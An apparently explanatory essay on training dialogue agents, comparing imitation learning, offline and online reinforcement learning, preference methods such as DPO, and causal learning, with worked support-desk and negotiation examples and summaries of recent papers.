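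If the model cannot represent the demonstrator, its error can again grow with length. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with log loss can then produce a model with about $T$ times the error of the best policy it can represent. No training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid this in the worst case. Other methods can, but they need an impractical amount of computation.

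Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give a simple example in which one text in $T$ is of a rare kind and the model has a single parameter for both kinds. One setting would get all the common texts right, but it makes the rare texts so improbable, token after token, that training moves the parameter to fit them and gets the common texts wrong, even with unlimited data. For simple models with a two-token vocabulary, the researchers found an efficient method that cuts the factor from $T$ to about $\sqrt{T}$. They also proved, under a standard assumption about computation, that no efficient method that returns a model of the same kind can do better in general.

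Large language models can represent far more than these toy models, so it is unclear how much this matters for chatbots. The proposed remedies also improve imitation rather than replace it. The case for learning from reward is stronger where even perfect imitation would not be good enough.

### Joining the strengths of different people

Levine imagines a technical-support service whose experts have different strengths. One is friendly and puts customers in a good mood, but often gets the answer wrong. Another knows the technology but is less charming. Suppose they handle equal numbers of similar customers, and that nobody can help a customer who stays angry. The percentages in this example are invented.

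| Who handles the call | Customers calmed | Calm customers helped | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly expert | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Technical expert | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Friendly opening, then technical fix | 90% | 80% | 72% |

A perfect imitator of both experts, which keeps the style it starts in, succeeds 29.5% of the time. Training it only on successful calls raises its success rate to only 29.7%, because those calls include 27 friendly ones for every 32 technical ones. Copying the technical expert alone gives 32%.

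Offline RL can find the combination by working backwards from the result. Many such methods learn action-values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the maximum is over the replies available there. Take $\gamma = 1$ and a reward of 1 for a solved problem. For a calm customer, the technical fix is worth 0.8 and the friendly expert's attempt 0.3, so the calm state is worth 0.8. A friendly opening leads to that state 90% of the time and is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while a technical opening is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

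The maximum is essential because a method that scored each opening by how the recorded calls ended would give the friendly opening 0.27 and choose the technical one. The friendly expert's failed calls are also useful because they show how to calm people down.

This calculation treats all calm customers as being in the same state. If the state is instead the full transcript, the records contain no example of a technical fix after a friendly opening, so the system has to treat a customer who calmed down after a chat much like one who was calm anyway. Levine expects pretraining to help, because a model that represents customers' moods can better predict what they will type. The calculation also assumes that both groups have equally difficult problems.

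Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, whose authors include Levine, worked out when offline RL should win. They measure how well the records cover the best policy with a number $C^*$, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often the records contain it. In the support example, the best policy gives a calm customer the technical fix in 90% of calls. The records contain that step in only 20%, so $C^*$ is 4.5. If a conversation's total reward is at most 1, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best policy is at most

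$$\text{imitation: } \frac{(C^*-1)\,T}{2} + \frac{|S|\,T}{N} \qquad\quad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|\,T}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|\,T}{N}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $N$ is the number of recorded steps. As $N$ grows, the bound for offline RL falls to zero, but the first term for imitation stays where it is. More recordings of mediocre calls do not make a copy of them any less mediocre.

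If the records come from the best policy itself, $C^*$ is 1 and imitation has about the best guarantee any method can offer without further assumptions. For records that are nearly as good, Kumar and colleagues found that offline RL can still do better than imitation if the system will meet different starting situations from those in the records, or if only a few states are critical, meaning that few actions are acceptable there. For example, a robot can cross an open room by many routes but has to be careful at a narrow doorway. Most small talk on a support call is like the open room, and an imitator has to learn to reproduce it with no signal that it hardly matters.

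Offline RL on noisy data can even outperform imitation of the same amount of expert data. If the noisy data include mistakes but still cover the states and actions that the best policy uses, the upper bound on offline RL's shortfall grows with $\sqrt{T}$, while the bound for imitation grows with $T$.

The experiments used robots and games, not dialogue. On three simulated grasping tasks, imitating an expert succeeded 14.5% to 33.2% of the time, while offline RL with an equal amount of noisier data succeeded 85.7% to 92.4% of the time. But on four tasks with human demonstrations, offline RL had no clear advantage. It was ahead at hammering (78.1% to 71.0%), behind at opening a door (79.1% to 86.3%) and about level on the other two. Without careful tuning, it generally did worse than imitation. Records of competent human agents may be more like these demonstrations than the noisy grasping data.

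### Judging and producing

Much of chatbots' reward training starts from comparisons between replies, and there is a good argument that RL should add nothing in that case. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model trained on comparisons cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. Having the chatbot write new replies for the reward model to score adds none either.

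The alternative to RL here is to train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The best-known such method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It works because any policy can also serve as a reward model that scores each reply by its log-probability. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and direct training produce the same policy if the reward model can express exactly the same scores as the policy and both methods find their best solutions.

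Training with a reward model can work better than training directly on human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested both approaches on models that summarised Reddit posts. In the RL-like version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the best and the worst. The direct version trained on the human comparisons themselves. Both versions started from the same model and used the same human comparisons and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version with a reward model beat reference summaries 10 to 12 percentage points more often than the direct version did. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made little further difference, so the advantage did not seem to come from extra training alone.

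They favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A simple rule for recognising good summaries takes fewer examples to learn than a policy for writing them, and RL then only has to search among policies that score well under that rule. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports this explanation.

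They also tested cases where judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. When the summaries had only two words, the advantage shrank to about 1 point. It disappeared when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. A judge would need to know the human-written summary to apply that score, and a model that knew the summary could write it out.

Judging text is not always easier than producing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models check facts better than they produce them only at certain levels of exposure to those facts in training, and that on some other tasks they produce better than they check. Results for open-ended writing are more encouraging. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) rewards a model according to comparisons between pieces of text. Trained models beat their untrained versions 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and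 75.2% at 14 billion.

RL can also add little once a model has learned from good demonstrations. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used a program to grade models on diagnosing failed AI training runs. In a pilot, imitating 1,200 good answers raised the score on the harder tasks from 31.1 to 78.5 out of 100. In the main experiment, RL after imitation added 0.22 points on familiar kinds of task, which was not distinguishable from zero, and 0.33 on unfamiliar ones. The RL method learns by comparing attempts at the same task, but the model tended to make the same mistake on every attempt, which left few differences to learn from.

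The argument that RL adds no information depends on two features of Swamy and colleagues' setting. Their reward model learns only from the comparisons, and each action does nothing but add one token to the text. In a live conversation, the other speaker's response to a new reply is new information, as is a record of whether the customer's problem stayed solved.

In dialogue, it is usually easy to judge afterwards whether a customer has calmed down. Predicting which reply will calm the customer is harder, and may be nearly as hard as writing that reply.

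### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, question whether RL is the right description of RLHF at all. An RL objective with nothing else in it is at its highest when the model always produces the single reply with the most reward. Developers normally prevent this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$:

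$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is a complete reply, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief in the light of evidence. The original model is the prior, and the reward acts as the evidence.

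Suppose the original model begins 10% of support calls with the friendly opening and 90% with the technical one, and their rewards are the values calculated earlier, 0.72 and 0.32. The friendly opening's share rises to 86% with $\beta = 0.1$, but only to 14% with $\beta = 1$. If the original model never used the friendly opening, no reward could introduce it, because the reward only scales the opening's original share, which would be zero.

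Korbak and colleagues conclude that staying close to a target distribution, rather than maximising reward, explains why RLHF works. Maximising reward without the penalty makes a model's text repetitive and less fluent, while some methods that match a target distribution without RL do about as well as RLHF. They acknowledge that their account is preliminary and gives little guidance on settings such as $\beta$. The penalty may also matter less in practice than the theory suggests, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that it often changes little compared with stopping training early.

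The formula shows that this kind of RL shifts probability among replies that the original model could already give. The trained model is still just as goal-directed, because the formula describes the same policy that RL would reach if it fully succeeded, and a policy that nearly always chooses the more successful opening does so however we describe it.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) extends the proof to whole sequences of steps. In conversation, however, the policy controls only one side. Every customer in the successful support calls calmed down, so giving those calls more weight also gives more weight to customers who calm down. A chatbot can choose the friendly opening more often, but one customer in ten will still stay angry. Planning a conversation therefore requires averaging over what the other person may do, as in the calculation that gave 72%.

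### Which conversations favour reward

A technical-support desk is close to the ideal case for learning from reward. Its agents have different strengths, its records include plenty of failures, and the company can check whether a customer called back about the same problem. A call may last twenty turns, but a few of them usually determine the outcome.

RL has little to gain on a hotel booking line where everyone follows a good script. The records contain no better approach to piece together, and most callers want the same few things. A model that fits the records well should already do about as well as the staff, and poorly tuned RL could make it worse.

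The choice is less clear for tutoring. Exam scores can supply the reward. Lessons are also long, and Swamy and colleagues expect RL's advantage to grow on tasks that need planning over several turns, although they did not test this. But if no tutor in the records ever explained fractions well, offline RL has no good explanation to learn from, and the system would have to practise on students or on a simulator. Data may also be scarce. Levine used tens of thousands of interactions when he applied offline RL to dialogue, and he warned that some tasks might have only a handful of complete conversations.

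The case for learning from reward is weakest for a conversation with a friend about a bad day. People may not know even afterwards whether it helped, and two listeners could disagree about which reply was kinder. Learning a reward model for such conversations could be as hard as learning to hold them.

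## What would causal learning add?

Causal learning is meant to help a model learn why people said what they did. Imitation and offline RL both learn from records of what people said, and these records often leave out the reasons. A model that copies a reply without learning the reason for it may use it at the wrong moment, however many records it trains on.

### Why saying something is not evidence for it

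Suppose support staff can see each customer's account and say "your card has expired" only when it has. The card has expired in 20% of calls. Anyone who reads that sentence in a transcript can conclude that the customer's card has expired.

Now suppose a language model learns to copy the staff but cannot see the accounts. It says "your card has expired" in 20% of calls, whether or not the card has expired, so the statement is true one time in five. In the transcripts, everything that follows this sentence fits an expired card, so the model continues as if it had checked and explains how to order a new card.

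The mistake is to confuse observing an action with taking it. Let $a$ be the statement that the card has expired. Causal theory writes $do(a)$ when someone brings $a$ about without regard to its usual causes. The two probabilities are

$$P(\text{expired} \mid a) = \frac{1 \times 0.2}{1 \times 0.2 + 0 \times 0.8} = 1 \qquad\quad P(\text{expired} \mid do(a)) = 0.2$$

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that staff make the statement if the card has expired and if it hasn't. The model's guess doesn't depend on whether the card has expired, so those two numbers don't apply to it, and the correct belief after guessing is still 20%.

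The difference matters most when the customer objects. Suppose that 60% of customers with a valid card would reply that it worked this morning, and so would 10% of those with an expired one. After that reply, the probability that the card has expired should fall from 20% to 4%. A model that treats its own guess that the card has expired as a statement by staff keeps the probability at 100%, because staff never say that a valid card has expired.

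Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call such errors self-delusions. Their paper opens with an imagined chat in which a fast-food AI says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that the menu has tacos instead, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks.

The paper also simulates a gambling game with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. A demonstrator who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator who doesn't know the best arm starts with a random pull. If it counts that pull as the demonstrator's, its belief that this arm is the best jumps from 20% to 60%. Even if the pull pays nothing, the belief only drops to 33%, when it should be 8%. In two of the three 20-pull runs shown for this kind of imitator, it spent most of its pulls on a wrong arm.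 When the simulation treated the imitator's pulls as interventions, all three runs ended on the best arm.

Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching" as a remedy. As in DAgger, the model conducts the conversation and is trained on the replies an expert would have given. Here the expert can see the account. If the model has wrongly said that the card has expired, the expert's next reply will be a correction, so the model learns that its own earlier statements are not evidence about the account. The bias this corrects is different from compounding error. A perfect copy of the expert's behaviour would have no errors to compound, but the bias remains however large the model is and however much data it has.

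Counterfactual teaching needs an expert in every training conversation. Ortega and colleagues left open how to do the same from recordings alone. If the model says something the recorded employee did not, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Even if another recording begins with the model's sentence, that customer's account may be in a different state.

Giving the model access to the customer's account is often easier than causal learning. The delusion disappears when the model can observe the hidden facts, and it is small when the conversation soon reveals them. But account access doesn't help with facts that no database records, such as whether the customer is lying or about to give up.

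RL on the model's own conversations also avoids the problem, because it scores the statement by what happens when the model makes it. Offline RL doesn't avoid it. Suppose a new card resolved every call from a customer whose card had expired, while staff resolved 70% of the other calls. An offline method without access to the accounts would value "your card has expired" at 1 and everything else at 0.7. It would then tell every caller that their card had expired, which would be false in 80% of calls.

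### Can language models discover causes?

*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes language models as cultural technologies, like print or libraries, which pass on what people already know. It argues that imitation spreads knowledge, but somebody first has to discover it by acting on the world and seeing what happens. If this is right, a text predictor could repeat every known way of calming a customer but would struggle to find a new one.

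Their experiments used models that are now outdated. In one experiment, people had to hold a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve. They could choose a coffee lid, which goes with coffee but doesn't help; a plant pot, which does help; or a succulent. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object in 85.2% of such problems, and adults in 95.7%. GPT-4 chose it in 75.9% and GPT-3.5 in 58.9%.

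The other experiments used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. Several language models struggled to draw the right conclusions from a written description of the children's trials. The comparison was uneven, since the children chose their own tests and the models only read about them. Deep RL algorithms struggled too, so the results gave no reason to think that adding a reward would be enough.

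Newer models do much better. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new tool problems and added a second tempting but useless object to each. GPT-4o scored 85% when told to assess each object separately before choosing, less than a percentage point below the 100 British adults tested. Without that instruction, it trailed them by at least 12 points. Gjerde and colleagues also point out that nobody concluded from the 2023 results that children can't innovate, even though children trailed adults by more than GPT-4 trailed children.

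In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik (2026), let people and models run their own tests on a blicket-style machine. Players had to find out which of four objects could start the machine, and whether any one of those was enough or all of them were needed together. There were 32 possible explanations. The table shows how many people or model runs got everything right.

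| Player | Any one is enough | All are needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The second rule is harder because a successful test of two objects together doesn't show whether one of them would have been enough. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, did better than the adults, and in the games it solved it needed about as many tests as they did (10.4 against 11.2). So the 2023 claim that language models can't discover causes in such games is out of date. But GPT-5 is not a pure text predictor, so we can't tell from its score how much of its skill came from prediction.

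Samiei and colleagues also tested people who could not run their own experiments. Under the harder rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's. A third group chose tests but saw the results of another person's tests, and only 12% of them succeeded. People apparently benefit from seeing what their own choices lead to. A chatbot that learns from recordings, like the people who watched, sees only the results of someone else's choices.

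Models still struggle with some recent tests. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave ten models problems such as opening a sealed box without a knife, where a key would work because its tip is hard and sharp. The models often picked a plausible object, but performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the part and property that made it work. *CausalGame* (2026) tests agents in games with hidden causes. In one, the agent sees only the drones that survived, so it has to account for those that did not return. No agent reasoned reliably about causes. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents experimented on simulated gene-like networks with a hidden fault. They could often repair a network while giving the wrong explanation of the fault, even when their experiments had produced the evidence they needed. Similarly, a support agent could get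 a customer's printer working without finding out why it keeps failing.

### Empowerment as a reward

If discovery requires experiments, a system needs an incentive to perform them. An ordinary reward gives it little incentive to try actions that do not soon increase that reward. One alternative is to reward information itself, but a system rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching television static, which is always unpredictable.

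Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, suggest rewarding empowerment, an idea from research on artificial life and RL. A system has high empowerment if it can bring about many different outcomes and its actions reliably determine which one occurs. The usual measure is the mutual information between actions $A$ and outcomes $O$,

$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$$

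where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome beforehand and $H(O \mid A)$ is what remains once the action is known. An ordinary light switch can give 1 bit, and a dimmer with eight equally spaced settings can give 3. If the dimmer chose a brightness at random each time, it would give 0, since knowing how far someone turned it would not help to predict the light. Television static earns nothing for the same reason.

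On one philosophical account, X causes Y if changing X would change Y, so a system that looks for actions with reliable effects is looking for causes. Yiu and colleagues argue that a better causal model necessarily increases empowerment, and that seeking empowerment improves the model. They acknowledge that nobody has yet fully formalized the link between causal learning and empowerment.

Babies behave as if control were rewarding. In experiments from the 1970s, researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile. Three-month-olds learned to kick to move it, and in similar studies babies kept going after they had mostly stopped looking at the result. More recent work found that they alternated between kicking and lying still, which makes the mobile move less but lets them see what their kicking does.

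In the group's own experiment, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines make stars. One machine always made stars of the same size, another made stars of random sizes, and on the third the size of the slot determined the size of the star. When asked to make an even smaller star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the new small slot on the third machine, compared with 33% expected by chance. But when asked which machine they would keep to play with, the children spread their choices almost evenly. This fits the theory poorly, because one would expect children to seek empowerment when they play.

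The experiment shows that people recognise control and use it, but not that an artificial agent with this reward would learn causes, let alone converse well. In a conversation, the outcomes include what the other person does. A clarifying question would earn this reward mainly by making the system's later remarks more effective, and learning which flattery works on whom would earn it in the same way. A designer would need to add another reward to favour the question over the flattery.

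### Learning to experiment from text

A model trained only on text may still learn how to experiment. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, has argued that a system trained only on observed data cannot reason about actions, whatever its objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that text is full of other people's experiments. The results in a scientific paper are still experimental results, even for someone who only reads about them.

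One experiment used five variables, A to E, that affected one another differently in each episode. An expert changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. A model learned only by imitating the expert in episodes where D never affected E. In the test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The model changed each variable in turn, found that D now affected E, and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched rules based on correlations.

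The same researchers tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction. It played a written game in which one feature of the objects (colour, shape or texture) secretly determined which object was correct. The prompt contained four example games, and the correct feature in the test had never been correct in the examples. The model succeeded when the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not without them.

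These results are compatible with Ortega's argument because the experts differ. Lampinen's expert discovers the hidden facts through experiments that appear in the record, so an imitator can copy the whole process, whereas Ortega's expert already knows the facts. In a call centre, a model can learn how to check whether a card has expired from an employee who asks the customer for the date on it. If the employee silently looks the date up, the record contains only the answer. A company could therefore reduce the problem by training on calls in which staff ask for the information they need.

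Lampinen and colleagues expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies than models that only read about experiments. Their own tests used small systems with few possible experiments.

### Must a capable agent have a causal model?

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind prove theorems about what an agent must know to cope with a wide range of changes to its environment. For example, the card company might replace its old cards, so that only 2% of callers have an expired one. An agent that knows about the change should blame expiry much less often, whereas a copyist would still blame it in 20% of calls.

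They prove that if an agent makes the best decision after every change of this kind, then in almost all environments its decisions determine the full causal model of whatever affects its success. To prove this, they vary the mixture of changes and find the points where the best decision flips. From those points they work out the probabilities and which variables affect which. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered model has small errors, roughly in proportion to the agent's shortfall.

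The theorem covers only decisions that do not change the environment, such as a diagnosis. A reply in a conversation affects what the other person says next, so the proof doesn't apply, although Richens and Everitt expect it could be extended.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions to change the environment. Their agent can pursue many goals, including sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They show how to recover the probability $P$ that an action leads to a given result, with an error of at most

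$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent a choice between incompatible goals. Suppose the seller from the first example, whose counter-offers succeed 90% of the time, can make ten of them. A capable seller would aim for more than eight successes rather than eight or fewer, because it has a 74% chance of getting them. It would not choose ten out of ten over nine or fewer, because the chance of that is only 35%. The threshold at which its choice switches shows roughly what information about buyers it must have. With $\delta = 0.1$, the formula limits the error in the estimated success rate to 14 percentage points for $n = 11$ and 4.5 for $n = 101$.

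Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. This suggests that training on single replies does less to make a chatbot learn how people respond than training on whole conversations would.

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, but an agent can never see everything in another person's mind. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. The model that these proofs recover predicts the results of the agent's own actions, but it is not fully causal because it need not show which of two simultaneous events caused the other.

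Neither theorem favours reward over imitation, because both apply to an agent however it was trained. They are also consistent with the result that agents repaired networks they could not explain, since fixing one fault is much less than succeeding across a wide range of changes or goals. An agent cannot learn a causal structure that its training data do not determine, and the model that never sees the accounts has this limitation.

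### Little evidence from dialogue

Almost none of this has been tested on dialogue, and none of these studies measured whether causal training makes a chatbot better at talking to people. The evidence comes from gambling arms, blocks, tools, star machines and small artificial environments, and the only conversation in Ortega's paper is imaginary.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by training one model on calls in which staff silently look up the account and another on calls in which they ask the customer. Both models would then answer new callers without seeing the accounts. If Ortega is right, the first model should more often state a cause it cannot know, and stick to it after the customer objects.

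## How is a dialogue agent trained by reinforcement learning?

In each step of reinforcement learning on live conversations, the model holds a batch of conversations with a partner, and a program or a judge scores each one. An update then makes the replies in the higher-scoring conversations more probable and those in the lower-scoring ones less probable. Training repeats this step many times.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, describe a typical set-up. The agent being trained plays a seller and bargains for up to 12 rounds over a contract with seven to ten terms. GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4-mini plays the buyer. The seller scores between 0 and 1 for an agreement, depending on how well the contract suits its side, and −0.3 if there is no agreement. It also loses a little for malformed messages and drawn-out talks. Each training step uses 128 conversations,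 so a run of 104 steps takes 13,312. Few companies would let a partly trained seller negotiate with that many customers, so the partner is usually a simulator.

### The policy gradient

The update follows the gradient of the average score with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$. To find it, write down the probability of a whole conversation $\tau$ with $T$ replies:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

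The factor $\pi_\theta$ is the chance that the model gives reply $a_t$, and the last factor is the chance of the partner's response. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The gradient of the average score is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

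where $G(\tau)$ is the conversation's total score. This is the policy gradient. The partner's factors have dropped out because they do not contain $\theta$: changing the seller's parameters does not change how a given buyer would respond to a given message. Developers can therefore estimate the gradient from conversations and scores alone, without a formula for the partner's behaviour.

For the same reason, they leave the partner's words out of the loss. The model still reads those words as part of the transcript but is not trained to write them. Suppose a buyer in a high-scoring chat writes "Fine, I'll pay $480". If the loss included that sentence, the seller model would become more likely to produce it, and might start writing the buyer's lines as well as its own.

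### Comparing conversations with the same start

When every score is positive, the formula raises the probability of the replies in every conversation, including the worst. It raises those in better conversations more, and since probabilities must add up to one, over many samples these replies become more likely at the expense of the others. Subtracting a baseline from each score speeds this up by removing much of the noise in the gradient without changing its average.

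Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method long standard in RLHF, takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the score from the text so far. This network is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the other attempts supply the baseline:

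$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

Suppose the seller holds four conversations from the same starting scenario, and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update lowers the probability of what the seller wrote in the first two conversations and raises it in the last two. The lowest- and highest-scoring conversations have three times the weight of the middle two.

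Because all four conversations start from the same scenario, the seller gets no extra credit when the buyer has a large budget. But dividing by the standard deviation means that trivial differences in score can drive a full-sized update. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give the same advantages as evenly spaced scores that are much further apart. If all four conversations score the same, the model learns nothing from them. Lambert notes that GRPO usually needs far more samples per prompt than PPO does. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers to each mathematics question, and generating 64 whole negotiations would take much more computation.

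### Keeping each update small

The full GRPO objective adds two restraints:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{k=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,k}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,k},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big\}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in conversation $i$, and the ratio $\rho$ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that held the conversation. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token in a good conversation started with a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% doesn't increase the objective further. This limits how much one batch of conversations can change the model. As a side effect of dividing by $|o_i|$, each token in a failed conversation gets half the correction if the conversation is twice as long.

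The other restraint is the penalty for drifting from the original model $\pi_0$. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token as $\pi_0/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_0/\pi_\theta) - 1$, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Tabacof and Joglekar use the same strength as *DeepSeekMath*, $\beta = 0.04$. At that strength, a token whose probability has risen from 20% to 40% incurs a penalty of 0.008, which is negligible beside an advantage of 1.34. For a token that has risen from 0.1% to 50%, the penalty is 0.21. The penalty thus has little effect on the choice among tokens that were already fairly likely, and mainly discourages those that the original model would almost never have produced.

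The penalty does not guarantee readable text. Tabacof and Joglekar kept it in place when they trained their smallest seller at ten times the usual learning rate, but 91.6% of the seller's messages still contained fragments of code meant for the scoring program, and 53.4% began with "I appreciate".

### Credit assignment

In the GRPO example, every token the seller wrote in the best conversation gets an advantage of 1.34. If the seller sent twenty messages and one nearly lost the sale, that message also gets 1.34. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) gives the opposite case, in which a seller mentions a compelling feature of the product and the sale follows several turns later.

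With enough conversations the errors cancel, because a bad message appears more often in bad conversations. If one remark raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 60%, detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 200 conversations with the remark and 200 without it. A model that varies twenty messages at once has to separate many such effects from the same scores.

Levine objects that people asked to rate each reply as it comes may find it hard to predict where a reply will lead. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high opening price, which looks like a mistake until it turns out to be part of a strategy.

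### Estimating the value of each reply

One solution is to learn the value of each action, which requires deciding whether an action is a token or a whole reply. This decision makes no difference to the plain policy gradient with a single final score, because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It matters a great deal for a learned value. If each token is an action, twenty replies of 50 tokens each contain 1,000 decisions, and information about the result has to travel back through all of them. If each reply is an action, there are only twenty decisions, but there are far too many possible replies for any method to check them all for the best one.

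Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), a form of offline RL, treats each token as an action. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) train one model to imitate the recorded conversations and another to estimate the action-value $Q$ of each possible next token and the value $V$ of the text so far. ILQL trains $V$ towards the upper end of the $Q$ values for recorded tokens by penalising underestimates more than overestimates. This avoids taking the maximum $Q$ over all tokens, which would be risky because estimates for tokens that nobody used are unreliable.

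In the earlier sales example, the value of the opening state is $409.60 with an ordinary average. If underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, $V$ is $425.41, much closer to the $432 that a counter-offer is worth.

When the system writes, it adjusts the imitator's probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{imitator}}(a \mid h)\; e^{\beta\,(Q(h,a) - V(h))}$$

where $h$ is the text so far and $\beta$ sets how strongly the values count. If rewards are in tens of dollars, $\beta$ is 1 and each reply is a single token, the chance of a counter-offer rises from 30% to 91%.

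*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) treats both whole replies and single tokens as actions. A critic network learns the value of whole replies from all the conversations held so far. The model that writes the replies still learns token by token with the policy gradient, but every token in a reply gets that reply's estimated advantage instead of the final score. A useful question early in a failed conversation can therefore still earn credit. Zhou and colleagues prove that the worst-case error bound is larger for a token-level critic than for a reply-level one by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a reply. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, the factor is 7.6.

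Snell and colleagues had found the opposite: ILQL scored better and ran about four times faster with tokens as actions than with whole replies. But their reply-level versions picked the highest-value reply from several candidates generated by a fixed imitation model, so they could never produce anything better than the best candidate. ArCHer, by contrast, also trains the model that generates the replies.

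Both papers compared their methods with imitation on guessing games. One form of imitation, called filtered imitation, copies only the best recorded conversations. In the games, the agent loses a point for each turn that ends without success. In the picture game, the agent asks questions about an image it cannot see, and in one version it loses two more points whenever the answer is a plain yes or no.

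| Offline test | Imitation | Filtered imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL, picture game, ordinary reward | −5.25 | −5.07 | −5.21 |
| ILQL, picture game, yes/no penalty | −10.85 | −7.48 | −5.57 |
| ArCHer, Twenty Questions | −16.8 | −15.4 | −14.1 |

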